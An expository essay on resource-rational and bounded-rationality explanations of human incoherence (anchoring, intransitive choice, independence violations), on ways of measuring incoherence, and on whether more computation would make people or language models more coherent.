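# Resource-rational accounts of human incoherence and whether more compute would remove it

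## The question and the background it needs

A person's judgments and choices are coherent if they are all consistent with one set of probabilities and one utility function (a scale for how good outcomes are). People are often incoherent. Some of this incoherence seems to result from thinking quickly, and researchers in psychology, economics and AI disagree about whether a mind with more computation available would still show it.

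The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, described one such failure. An experimenter spun a wheel of fortune in front of the subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. The subjects first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25 among subjects who had seen 10 and 45 among those who had seen 65. Psychologists call this effect anchoring, because the number considered beforehand pulls the estimate towards it. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

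A wheel spin carries no information about the United Nations, so it gave people no reason to change their beliefs about African membership. No single set of beliefs produces an estimate of 25 after one spin and 45 after another. This inconsistency is separate from inaccuracy, because people who answered 45 whatever the wheel showed would be consistent even if 45 were badly wrong.

In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product on the blackboard. The median estimate was 2,250 in the group that saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 in the group that saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that the students multiplied the first few numbers, ran out of time, and adjusted too little from that partial result. With a pencil and two minutes, the gap between the groups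 would presumably vanish. It is much less clear what a person would do with two minutes in the wheel experiment, because someone who does not know how many African countries belong to the United Nations cannot work it out the way one works out a product.

### Expected utility and its rules

The usual standard of coherent choice is expected utility theory. An option is a list of possible outcomes $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ with probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_n$ that add up to 1. Its expected utility is the utility of each outcome, weighted by its probability:

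$$V(P) = \sum_i p_i \, u(x_i)$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes two bets that each either lose €10 or win €20. The chance of losing is one half in the first bet and two thirds in the second. For someone whose utility is just the number of euros, the first is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5 and the second is worth ⅔ × (−10) + ⅓ × 20 = 0, so the first is better. Someone who hates losing money might put the utility of the €10 loss at −25. The bets are then worth −2.5 and −10, and this person turns both down if staying out is worth 0. Neither person is incoherent, because expected utility theory allows different tastes and constrains only how they combine.

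John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that a person whose preferences meet a few conditions, called axioms, chooses as if maximizing an expected utility. Completeness requires that the person can rank any two options or call them equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this axiom as more a mathematical convenience than a principle of rationality. Continuity rules out preferring one thing infinitely more than another. The two axioms that matter most for human incoherence are transitivity and independence.

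Transitivity is the rule that whoever prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. A flat-hunter can violate it by choosing the larger of two flats unless their rents differ by at least €100, and otherwise choosing the cheaper one. Suppose flat A has 60 square meters for €1,000 a month, flat B has 55 for €940, and flat C has 50 for €880. The flat-hunter prefers A to B and B to C because each pair differs by only €60 in rent and the first flat is larger. But A costs €120 more than C, so the flat-hunter prefers C to A. No assignment of utilities to the three flats can reproduce this cycle. Tversky (1969) allowed that a method that violates transitivity may still be better once we count the effort of evaluating the options. Researchers also disagree about how often people have cyclic preferences. Much of the evidence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, compares choices made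 at different times, and a person whose preferences change between choices has not violated transitivity.

Independence requires that if a person likes P at least as much as Q, they also like a given chance of P, with R otherwise, at least as much as the same chance of Q, with R otherwise. The two mixtures differ only in the branch where P and Q appear. People often break this rule. Offered €30 for certain or an 80 percent chance of €40, many take the €30. Suppose they must first win a raffle, with a one in four chance, to receive the option they choose. The choice is then between a 25 percent chance of €30 and a 20 percent chance of €40, and many of the same people switch to the €40, although the only change is a three-quarters chance of getting nothing, which both options share. The economist Maurice Allais drew attention to choices of this kind in 1953.

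Coherent beliefs follow the rules of probability. One rule is that several events can't all happen together more often than any one of them happens. Tversky and Kahneman report a study by Maya Bar-Hillel in which people chose between bets. Drawing a red marble from a half-red bag has a probability of 0.50. Drawing seven reds in a row from a bag that is 90 percent red, replacing the marble each time, has a probability of 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. Most people preferred to bet on the seven draws. Most also preferred the half-red bag to a bet on at least one red in seven draws from a bag that is only 10 percent red, which wins 52 percent of the time. In both comparisons, the majority chose the less likely event. A manager makes a similar mistake in thinking that a project will probably finish on time when it has seven independent steps, each 90 percent likely to be on time, because the chance that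 all seven are on time is only about 48 percent.

### How the problem arose

Expected utility theory began as advice to gamblers and later became a theory of how people behave, which economists built their models on. According to *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020), psychologists from the 1950s treated it as a hypothesis about how people actually think. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon said that people in the early tests seemed to conform to the theory when choices were extremely simple, but departed widely from it when small complications were added.

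Experiments in the 1970s made the departures hard to dismiss. In one, Tversky and Kahneman showed people short personality sketches. They told one group that the sketches came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and another that the pool held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the odds that a given sketch described an engineer should have been (0.7/0.3)² ≈ 5.4 times as high in the first group. The two groups gave essentially the same answers. With no sketch, people correctly put the chance that someone was an engineer at 0.7 or 0.3, depending on the pool. But when they read a sketch of a man called Dick, written to contain nothing relevant to his profession, both groups said 0.5, so the irrelevant information made their estimates less accurate.

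Tversky and Kahneman attributed these errors to heuristics, mental shortcuts that take little effort and usually work well but fail in predictable ways. People judged whether Dick was an engineer by how much he resembled a typical one, and that resemblance does not depend on how many engineers are in the pool. Such an error is called a bias because it goes in the same direction each time.

Economists could already defend their theory with Milton Friedman's 1953 argument that a theory need not describe how people reason, so long as they behave as if they followed it. Simon replied that the experiments refuted this defense too, because they tested what people chose and not only how they reasoned. He wrote that people "do not even behave *as if*" they had done the calculations.

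Simon's alternative, which he called bounded rationality, was older than most of these experiments. In 1934 and 1935 he had studied how Milwaukee ran its playgrounds, and found two agencies that agreed on their aims but kept arguing over how to split the budget between upkeep and play supervision. According to his economics books, they should have shifted money between the two uses until the last dollar spent on each did equal good. They couldn't, because nobody had any measure of how much good a dollar did. The classical model, Simon later wrote, assumes a chooser who knows all the alternatives, can compute the consequences of each, and can compare them on one consistent scale. Bounded rationality is the rationality of people who can't do all this.

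Chess was one of Simon's examples of how far out of reach the ideal is. The rules fit on a page and both players can see the whole board, so a perfect player would only need to follow every line of play to its end, assuming the best replies throughout. But that would mean evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Simon's argument. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's credits Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, with first calculating the figure people usually quote, about 10¹²⁰ continuations. If each side has about 30 legal moves, one move by each gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and forty such pairs give 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰. Computers now play chess far better than any person, but they still examine only a tiny fraction of those continuations.

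Everyday life presents at least as many possibilities as chess. In *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) note that the work of exact logical or probabilistic reasoning grows exponentially with the number of things to consider. Three hundred yes-or-no facts can combine in 2³⁰⁰ ways, about 10⁹⁰. Reaching even one conclusion by exact reasoning might take longer than a lifetime.

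Simon proposed that a finite mind could satisfice instead of maximizing. A person selling a house, for example, sets an aspiration level, such as a price, and takes the first offer that meets it. The level rises if good offers come easily and falls in a bad market. Other economists kept maximization but included the cost of search, so that the seller waits for offers only as long as the expected gain from waiting exceeds the cost. Simon had shown that this was mathematically possible, but he thought it made the difficulty worse, because the seller now also has to work out how much calculation is worthwhile.

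The statistician Leonard Savage found the same problem in the theory of probability. To be fully coherent, someone betting on a remote digit of π must compute it, even if doing so costs more than the prize, because the digit follows from things the person already knows. Savage wondered whether the theory could be amended to allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected, but could not prove, that this would lead to paradox.

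In the 1980s and 1990s, AI researchers developed a standard of rationality for machines with limited computing power, called bounded optimality. A program meets it if no other program the machine can run would do better in the same environment. Some program must be the best of those the machine can run, so the machine can always meet this standard, whereas it may be unable to meet the classical ideal. Psychologists have since applied the idea to people as resource-rational analysis, which defines the best way to think as the one that best balances the quality of a decision against the time and mental effort used to reach it. They did so partly because others had used Simon's phrase "bounded rationality" too loosely. Lieder and Griffiths complain that if a psychologist attributes a bias to cognitive limits without saying which limits or how they produce it, infinitely many mechanisms fit the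 description.

### The same question about AI

The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training sets the adjustable values inside a model, and the number of these values is the model's size. Training compute is the computation developers use to build the model, and test-time compute is the computation the model uses to answer. Most test-time compute goes to reasoning tokens, which the model writes to work through a problem before it answers. "More compute" can therefore mean a bigger model, a longer training run or more reasoning before an answer, and an inconsistency that one of these removes may persist with the others.

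A language model's answers can also depend on chance. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same model can therefore give two different answers to the same question even when nothing has changed.

People who expect incoherence in AI to fade attribute it to limited resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a system able to improve itself would tend to remove its own inconsistencies, because they leave it worse off by its own standards. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has defended the related claim that sufficiently optimized agents will appear coherent. Part of the case rests on money pumps, which are series of trades that others could use to take an inconsistent agent's money.

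The opposing view is that every finite system stays bounded, because its tasks grow along with its powers. A machine that could play perfect chess would soon be given a harder task, such as running a supply chain. Simon had already described the ideal as unusable for both "men and computers", and bounded optimality starts from the same premise. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein goes further and claims that smarter systems are less coherent.

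Other researchers doubt that limited computation ever caused much of this incoherence. A language model learns from text by people who anchor, ignore base rates and contradict one another, and it may reproduce these habits however much computation it has. Thomas McCoy and colleagues argued in 2023 that some language model failures come from training to predict internet text, and appear even on simple tasks. Tversky and Kahneman had earlier made a related point about why people don't learn statistics from experience. People whose "90 percent certain" predictions come true only half the time would have to group their predictions by stated confidence and keep a tally to find this out. Hardly anyone does, and thinking longer about the next prediction doesn't supply the missing tally.

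Each of these views could be right about some inconsistencies and wrong about others, so we have to diagnose them case by case. We first measure the incoherence, then predict from the time and effort thinking takes which errors should shrink with more thinking, and check those predictions against experiments on people. For AI systems, we also have to account for their own limits and whatever they copied from human text, then ask how the result changes when tasks grow or others try to exploit the inconsistencies.

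## How to measure incoherence

Researchers use "incoherent" to describe at least four things: circular preferences, answers that change with an irrelevant detail, failures to prefer more of a good thing, and errors that vary from one attempt to the next. A person or a machine can do well on one measure and badly on another. More thinking can improve one and worsen another, so whether more computation would remove an inconsistency depends on how we measure it.

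### Counting cycles

The flat-hunter who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has a preference cycle. To find out how often someone does this, an experimenter offers three options two at a time, repeats this for many sets of three, and works out

$$\text{cycle rate} = \frac{\text{number of cyclic triples}}{\text{number of triples tested}}$$

A cycle rate above zero is hard to interpret without a baseline. The three pairwise choices among three options can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so someone who flipped a coin for every choice would produce cycles 25 percent of the time. *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive*, a study of fish, uses the equivalent baseline of six transitive results in eight. A cycle rate of 20 percent is therefore only slightly better than chance.

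Counting cycles can also make similar mistakes look very different. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine someone choosing among items numbered 0 to 101 who always prefers the higher number, with one exception. If the exception is preferring 0 to 2, there is one cycle, which runs through item 1. If the exception is preferring 0 to 101, there are 100 cycles, one through each item in between. In both cases, reversing one choice would make the person consistent.

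### Choosers who vary

People often choose differently when they face the same pair of options twice. To tell whether they have a stable ranking despite this variation, we need a model of the noise. In a random utility model, each option $i$ has a fixed score $\theta_i$. At every choice, the model adds random noise $\epsilon_i$ to the score, and the person picks $i$ over $j$ if $\theta_i + \epsilon_i > \theta_j + \epsilon_j$. The scores are coherent, and the choices vary only because of the noise.

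If the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option, the choices must obey a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, write $p_{ij}$ for the rate at which $i$ beats $j$ and state the rule as

$$p_{ik} \ge \max(p_{ij}, p_{jk}) \quad \text{whenever } p_{ij}, p_{jk} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

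If A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A must beat C at a rate no lower than the higher of those two rates. This is because A's lead over C is its lead over B plus B's lead over C, and an option with a bigger lead wins more often.

Suppose A beats B two times in three and B beats C three times in four. In the Bradley–Terry model, a common random utility model, the odds multiply, so 2 to 1 and 3 to 1 give 6 to 1 for A over C, or about 86 percent. That is more than 75 percent, the larger of the first two rates, so the triple satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. Now suppose A beats B and B beats C 90 percent of the time each, but A beats C only 70 percent of the time. The majority choices contain no cycle, because A still usually beats C. But the triple fails the test because 70 is less than 90, and no set of fixed scores with this kind of noise could produce these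 rates.

A language model's choice of a token fits the random utility model exactly, as Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show. The model computes a score $u_i$ for each token, and the software picks token $i$ with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$, the temperature, sets how random the choice is. Adding noise of a particular shape (the Gumbel distribution) to each score, in proportion to $\tau$, and taking the highest total gives the same probabilities. But this guarantees a consistent ranking only within one prompt. The model computes new scores for each new question, so its answers to A versus B, B versus C and A versus C can still form a cycle.

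Breaking the rule does not prove that someone has cyclic preferences, either. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a student who repeatedly offers his advisor a choice between two of three meeting places, A, B and C. She picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. She always picks the place nearer to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building on each of three days, so her ranking is ABC on Monday, BCA on Wednesday and CAB on Friday. Each ranking is transitive, and the cycle appears only when the student combines her choices across days.

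A person who always has some complete ranking in mind, though not always the same one, must satisfy the triangle inequality for every three options:

$$p_{xy} + p_{yz} - p_{xz} \le 1$$

The advisor just passes, because ⅔ + ⅔ − ⅓ = 1. The chooser with rates of 90, 90 and 70 percent fails, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. If B ranks above A at most 10 percent of the time, and C ranks above B at most 10 percent of the time, the ranking is ABC at least 80 percent of the time, so A must beat C at least that often. The table also includes weak stochastic transitivity, which requires only that A beat C at least half the time if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time.

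| A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak transitivity | Strong transitivity | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 75% | 86% | passes | passes | passes |
| 90% | 90% | 70% | passes | fails | fails |
| 67% | 67% | 33% | fails | fails | passes |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | passes | passes | passes |

The coin-flipper in the last row passes all three tests despite having no preferences. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) similarly note that several random ways of choosing produce few cycles, so a low cycle count does not show that someone has stable preferences.

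These measures can move in opposite directions when noise falls. Suppose the 67, 67 and 33 percent come from someone who really leans towards A over B, B over C and C over A, and whose choices are independent. A round of three choices then forms a cycle with probability (⅔)³ + (⅓)³ = ⅓. If more thinking removed the noise but left the leanings unchanged, the scatter would fall to zero and the cycle rate would rise from 33 to 100 percent.

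### Shifts caused by irrelevant features

The wheel of fortune experiment calls for another measure. We compare the answers to two versions of a question that differ only in something irrelevant. For anchoring, it helps to divide the shift by the distance between the anchors:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{\text{high-anchor estimate} - \text{low-anchor estimate}}{\text{high anchor} - \text{low anchor}} = \frac{45 - 25}{65 - 10} \approx 0.36$$

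People who ignored the wheel would score 0, and people whose estimates moved as far as the wheel did would score 1.

Buchanan and Foster use two versions of this measure for choices between investments. In the first, options A and B are the same investment under different labels, and the score is

$$1 - \frac{|P_A - P_B|}{P_A + P_B}$$

A system that picks A 70 percent of the time scores 0.6 instead of a perfect 1. The second test adds a third option that is clearly worse than the other two, which should not change the odds between them. If $D$ is the change in the logarithm of those odds, the score is $2/(1 + e^{|D|})$. Suppose a system picks A over B by 60 to 40. With the third option present, it picks A 60 percent of the time, B 20 percent and the bad option 20 percent. The odds have doubled from 1.5 to 3, so the score is 2/(1 + 2), or 0.67.

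A was the most frequent choice both times, so an experimenter who recorded only that would have found no incoherence. The language models in Buchanan and Foster's experiments ranked investments with almost perfect consistency but did worst on these two tests.

This measure depends on the feature really being irrelevant. A diner who sees snails on the menu may take them as a sign of a good kitchen and order the steak instead of the chicken. That inference is reasonable, but the measure would count the change in order as incoherent.

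### Preferring more of a good thing

If someone prefers one outcome to another, they should still prefer it after an improvement. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, turn this into a test for language models. They write seven versions of a statement, from least to most attractive, and compare each version 20 times with the same rival statement. If $p_t$ is the rate at which version $t$ wins, a coherent chooser should have

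$$p_1 \le p_2 \le \cdots \le p_7$$

The score is the share of these seven-step curves that never fall. In the example, the win rate rises at every step, reaching 0.50 for the fourth version and 0.65 for the fifth, so the curve passes. If the fifth rate were 0.48 instead, the curve would fail, because the fifth version would win less often than the fourth.

This is a strict standard for a noisy chooser. Someone whose true rates at two neighboring steps are 50 and 55 percent, and who makes 20 independent choices at each, will show a dip about a third of the time by chance. Ajayi and colleagues reduced this problem by setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model take its highest-scoring token.

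A system can also easily pass the test for the wrong reason, by always picking whichever option comes first. The statement comes first in half of the 20 comparisons and second in the other half, so this system has a win rate of 0.50 at every step, and its flat curve passes. The same system would score zero on Buchanan and Foster's label test.

### The share of error that comes from scatter

The fourth measure applies when a question has a correct answer. Suppose the answer is 10 and a system replies 12 on one attempt and 14 on another. Its average reply is 13, so its bias is 3. Each reply is 1 away from that average, so its variance is 1. The average squared error is (2² + 4²)/2 = 10, which is the squared bias of 9 plus the variance of 1. In Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, error-incoherence is the part of the total that comes from variance, added up over all the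 questions:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum \text{variance}}{\sum \text{error}}$$

The system in the example has an error-incoherence of 0.1. A score of 0 means that all of a system's errors are consistent, and a score of 1 means that all of them come from scatter.

Because this measure is variance's share of total error, it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If system A has a squared bias of 0.15 and a variance of 0.05, its total error is 0.20. If system B has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.03, its total error is only 0.04. But variance makes up 75 percent of B's error and 25 percent of A's, so B scores as three times as incoherent. The share rises whenever squared bias shrinks by a larger proportion than variance does.

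Hägele and colleagues note that a system can have lower error but higher error-incoherence. They measured variance as a share of error because they wanted to know whether AI failures will look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or like accidents, and the share is sensible for that purpose. But it is a poor measure of whether a system's answers agree with one another, and the variance itself is a better one.

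Scatter is also different from breaking the rules of expected utility. Someone who always picks A over B, B over C and C over A violates transitivity, but their choices have no variance. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* found the opposite in people with damage to part of the frontal lobe. Their choices varied, but the variation was compatible with a transitive ranking at each moment.

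### What a fitted utility function shows

A utility function can fit a system's choices even if the system is incoherent. Some researchers cite such a fit to argue that a system is coherent, but philosophers often reply, as Ajayi and colleagues note, that such functions are easy to find. If someone flips a coin to choose once between each pair of three options, the choices fit some ranking 75 percent of the time. With more comparisons, a perfect fit is less likely by luck, but researchers usually fit a random utility model, which treats any mismatch as noise. If we fit the Bradley–Terry model to the advisor's choices of meeting place, it gives all three places the same score. Those scores are a utility function, but they predict 50 percent for every pair when the true rates are 67 and 33.

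A better test is whether the fitted function predicts choices it was not fitted to, especially choices between altered versions of the same options. A function that passes this test might still be strange. For example, a system that always takes the first option maximizes a utility function that assigns the highest utility to whichever option comes first.

A coherent system can still be wrong, as people who answered 45 whatever number the wheel showed could be. Someone who is 90 percent sure that a fair coin will land heads, and 10 percent sure of tails, obeys the rules of probability but will lose money on average if they bet at those odds.

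### How coherent people are

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) reports the largest of these tests on people. In each of 25 rounds, 1,182 Dutch adults divided points between a blue and a red account, at an exchange rate that changed from round to round. The computer then picked one account at random, and only the points in that account counted.

Suppose one round allows up to 100 blue points or 50 red, or any mixture on the straight line between them, and another allows up to 50 blue or 100 red, with mixtures allowed in the same way. Someone takes 20 blue and 40 red in the first round, then 40 blue and 20 red in the second. In each round, they could have taken the combination they chose in the other round and had a fifth of the budget left, so the two choices contradict each other. The consistency score is the largest fraction to which we can shrink every budget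 so that no contradictions remain, which is 0.8 in this example.

The Dutch adults scored 0.881 on average, compared with 0.659 for simulated people who chose at random. Choi and colleagues found that 22.8 percent of the adults had no contradictions and 45.2 percent scored above 0.95, a common threshold for being close enough to consistent. People with higher scores also tended to be wealthier, even after controls for income and education.

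The average depends heavily on what counts as a mistake. Someone who puts every point in the blue account gets a perfect score of 1, because a utility function that values only blue points fits their choices. But both accounts are equally likely to pay, so whenever blue points are more expensive, this person could get more points with the same chance of payment by choosing red. To count such mistakes, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each person's choices, with blue and red swapped, and scored the two sets together. The average fell from 0.881 to 0.733, which more than doubled its distance from a perfect score.

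The evidence on cycles is more disputed. In Tversky's 1969 experiment, students chose repeatedly between gambles in which a larger prize came with a slightly smaller chance of winning. He tested only the eight of 18 students whose answers in a first session suggested they would be intransitive, and he concluded that five were. Regenwetter and colleagues re-analyzed his data with the triangle inequality and found one significant violation. They then ran the experiment on 18 unscreened students, using three sets of gambles. Only two of the 54 resulting data sets violated the inequality significantly, which is about what chance would produce, and both came from the same student.

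The measures disagreed sharply for one student in this experiment. On gambles that all had the same expected value, the student produced 49 cycles in 200 triples, about as many as random choices would, but still satisfied the triangle inequality perfectly. The student probably hardly cared which gamble to take.

*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) compared specific models of intransitive choice with transitive ones, using data from Tversky's experiment and four repetitions of it. The choices of about 35 percent of the 116 people strongly supported a model that violates weak stochastic transitivity, and those of about 23 percent strongly supported one that violates the triangle inequality. These percentages count 26 people whom the original experimenters screened out and never fully tested, so the shares among those fully tested are higher. But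 the experiments used gambles that Tversky had designed to produce cycles.

Most people's choices between simple gambles seem compatible with transitive preferences. A minority may have truly cyclic preferences, but the estimated size of that minority depends on the gambles and on the model of noise. In *Dominance and transitivity*, Birnbaum asked 220 people each question four times to separate real violations of transitivity from slips, and found a violation rate of about 3 percent. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* uses response times as well as choices to separate preferences from noise, and attributes a substantial proportion of the violations in two data sets to truly cyclic preferences.

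## How to model thinking as a cost

To predict whether someone would have avoided a measured inconsistency by thinking longer, we need to model the benefits and costs of thinking. In the simplest model, people keep thinking as long as they expect the next step to improve their decision by more than the step costs. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) defines the value of computation as the expected improvement minus the cost of deliberation. People who follow this rule stop when that value falls to zero, which usually leaves some error uncorrected.

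Suppose someone is choosing a phone contract. Picking the lowest monthly fee takes one minute, and comparing total costs takes 31. The quick method leaves the person €10 worse off on average. It also makes them inconsistent, because they may accept a contract when part of the price is hidden in a set-up charge but reject it when the same total is spread over the monthly fees. If a minute of their time is worth 50 cents, the extra 30 minutes are worth €15, which is more than the €10 saved, so the quick method is better despite the inconsistency. At 20 cents a minute, the extra time is worth only €6, so the careful comparison is better.

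People who look only one step ahead can stop thinking too soon, because some steps help only in combination. Looking up when a train leaves doesn't help much without looking up how long it takes to reach the station. Lieder and Griffiths therefore compare complete methods of deciding instead of single steps.

### The equation and the five steps

Their equation defines the best heuristic, $h^*$, as

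$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in H_B} \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[u(\text{result})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\text{cost}(t_h, \rho, \lambda)\big] \Big)$$

A brain $B$ can carry out a set of heuristics $H_B$, and $h$ is one of them. The first term is the expected utility of the judgment or decision that $h$ produces. The second is the expected cost of producing it, which depends on the time $t_h$ the heuristic takes, the mental resources $\rho$ it occupies (such as working memory), and the value $\lambda$ of using one unit of those resources elsewhere for one unit of time. Both expected values depend on the person's starting situation and beliefs, and on the environment, meaning which problems come up and how often.

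Lieder's *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality* gives a simpler version for choosing between known strategies. The best strategy maximizes $\mathbb{E}[R] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[T]$, where $R$ is the reward, $T$ is the time taken and $\gamma$ is what a unit of time is worth. In the phone example, $\gamma$ is 50 cents a minute.

Resource-rational analysis is a procedure for applying the equation to a particular kind of thinking:

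1. Describe the problem the mind is solving, and its ideal solution.
2. Propose which methods the mind could use to approximate that solution, what they cost, and how much a more accurate answer is worth.
3. Find the method with the best trade-off between accuracy and cost.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
5. Revise the description of the problem or the assumptions about the mind, then repeat. Stop when the assumptions are realistic enough, even if people still depart from the predictions.

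Lieder and his colleagues applied this to a choice between seven bets. The color of a ball drawn from an urn determined what each bet paid. Participants knew the probability of each color but had to click on a box to see each payoff. The ideal solution is the bet with the highest expected payoff. In the model, taking in one payoff cost the equivalent of one cent, and no payoff exceeded 25 cents. A computer search for the best method produced a rule that no psychologist had described, which was to look only at payoffs for the most probable color and take the first bet that pays at least about 16 cents. In a follow-up experiment, people often used this rule when it was the best method under the model, which was when stakes were low and one color was much more likely than the rest.

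The rule is resource-rational but not coherent. If two bets both pay more than 16 cents on the likely color, a person using the rule takes whichever one they open first, so rearranging the screen can reverse their preference. This can happen because the equation ranks methods by average performance, and the method with the best average can still give inconsistent answers.

### Who solves the equation

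Lieder and Griffiths took their standard from bounded optimality, which Eric Horvitz, from 1987, and Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, in 1995, developed for machines that have to act in real time. The original theory scores a program by how well things go over its whole lifetime. The psychologists Richard Lewis and Andrew Howes pointed out in a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths's article that this theory needs no separate penalty for thinking. A slow program already scores badly because the world changes while it computes. Lieder and Griffiths divide a lifetime into separate decisions, and the cost term in their equation represents what thinking about each decision takes away from later ones.

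Simon objected that people would also have to calculate how much thinking is worthwhile. Lieder and Griffiths reply that people don't do this calculation, because they already have good heuristics for most situations from evolution, childhood development and learning, and only have to carry one out. Lieder reports experiments that support the claim about learning, in which people learned to think more if they had at first thought too little, and less if they had thought too much.

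This answer works only where evolution or learning had a chance to act. Lieder and Griffiths accept that people may not be resource-rational in new environments, in rare situations, or where many methods do almost equally well. Wei Ji Ma and Michael Woodford add that a learner would have to know how often each kind of problem occurs to recognize the best method, and nobody can learn this exactly from limited experience.

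### What thinking uses up

Energy is the obvious candidate for the cost of thinking. The human brain makes up 2 percent of the body's weight but uses 20 percent of its energy at rest (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025, *The metabolic costs of cognition*). Signaling uses about 70 percent of the energy in gray matter, which contains the cell bodies of neurons and most of the connections between them. David Attwell and Simon Laughlin's 2001 energy budget for rodent gray matter attributed 47 percent to electrical impulses and 34 percent to the effects of glutamate, a chemical messenger, on the receiving cells. Peter Lennie estimated in 2003 that impulses use so much energy that only about 1 percent of the brain's neurons can be substantially active at once.

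Hard thinking, however, adds little to the brain's energy use. Jamadar and colleagues estimate that the brain uses only 5 percent more energy during goal-directed thinking than at rest. If someone burns 1,600 kilocalories a day at rest, their brain uses 320 of them, or about 13 an hour, and an hour of concentration adds about 0.7 kilocalories. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) gives the example of someone watching television after an exhausting day, whose brain uses nearly as much energy as it did during the work.

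So people who refuse to spend another ten minutes on a decision are not saving a meaningful amount of energy. But if the energy supply lets only a few neurons be active at once, using them for one task keeps them from another. Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed in 2013 that mental effort feels unpleasant because of this opportunity cost, the value of the next best use of the same mental resources.

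Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau (2026), in *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?*, examine this proposal using the N-back task, in which participants see letters one at a time and report whether each matches the one N places earlier. Participants find the task more effortful as N rises, and will give up money or accept physical pain to avoid the hardest levels. But if the next best activity is daydreaming, its value is the same whatever N is, so it is unclear why 3-back feels more costly than 2-back. Perhaps 2-back leaves some capacity free for daydreaming and 3-back leaves less. Otto and colleagues think the theory may be under-constrained, because its success here depends on how we define opportunity cost.

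They also discuss why the mind can do so few demanding tasks at once. Tasks that share mental representations are easier to learn, because what a person learns in one carries over to the others, but they interfere when the person does them at the same time. If this is the main limit, a brain with more energy or more neurons might still have it, because it comes from how the mind is organized.

Opportunity cost also makes it less certain that a faster mind would be more coherent. Suppose the person choosing a phone contract could compare prices twice as fast. The careful method would then take 15 extra minutes, costing €7.50 at 50 cents a minute, and would be worth it. But if the person also did everything else twice as fast, a minute might be worth €1. The extra time would again cost €15, so they should still use the quick method and would be just as inconsistent. A faster mind has reason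 to be more careful only if its speed rises by a larger factor than the value of its time.

### Charging for information

Economists often put the price on information instead of time. In the theory of rational inattention, which Christopher Sims introduced in 2003, people could look at everything but have to ration their attention. A closely related theory, information-theoretic bounded rationality, has a simple formula. A person starts with a default probability $q_i$ of choosing each option $i$, and pays a price $\kappa$ per unit of information for moving away from the default. If option $i$ is worth $v_i$, the person sets the final probabilities $p_i$ to maximize

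$$\sum_i p_i v_i - \kappa \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The second sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the person keeps to the default and grows as they depart from it. Otto and colleagues describe a recent theory that uses the same quantity to explain why some thinking feels effortful. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the best choice is

$$p_i = \frac{q_i \, e^{v_i/\kappa}}{\sum_j q_j \, e^{v_j/\kappa}}$$

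If all the defaults are equal, this is the formula that turns a language model's scores into token probabilities, with $\kappa$ as the temperature. When $\kappa$ is very high, the person follows the defaults, choosing at random if they are equal. As $\kappa$ approaches zero, the probability that the person picks the most valuable option approaches one.

The formula also shows how an inconsistency can disappear when information is easy to get. Suppose one option is worth 3 and another is worth 1, and by default the person picks whichever comes first on the list 80 percent of the time.

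| Price of information, κ | Picks the better option when it is first | Picks the better option when it is second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 22% |
| 2 | 92% | 40% |
| 0.5 | over 99% | 93% |
| 0.2 | over 99% | over 99% |

At a price of 2, the person usually picks the better option when it comes first and the worse one when the order changes. At 0.2, the order hardly matters. But if the two options are worth the same, the exponential terms cancel and the person picks the first one 80 percent of the time at any price above zero. Both options in Buchanan and Foster's label test are the same investment, so the test would classify this person as inconsistent however low the price of information fell, even though they would lose nothing by being inconsistent.

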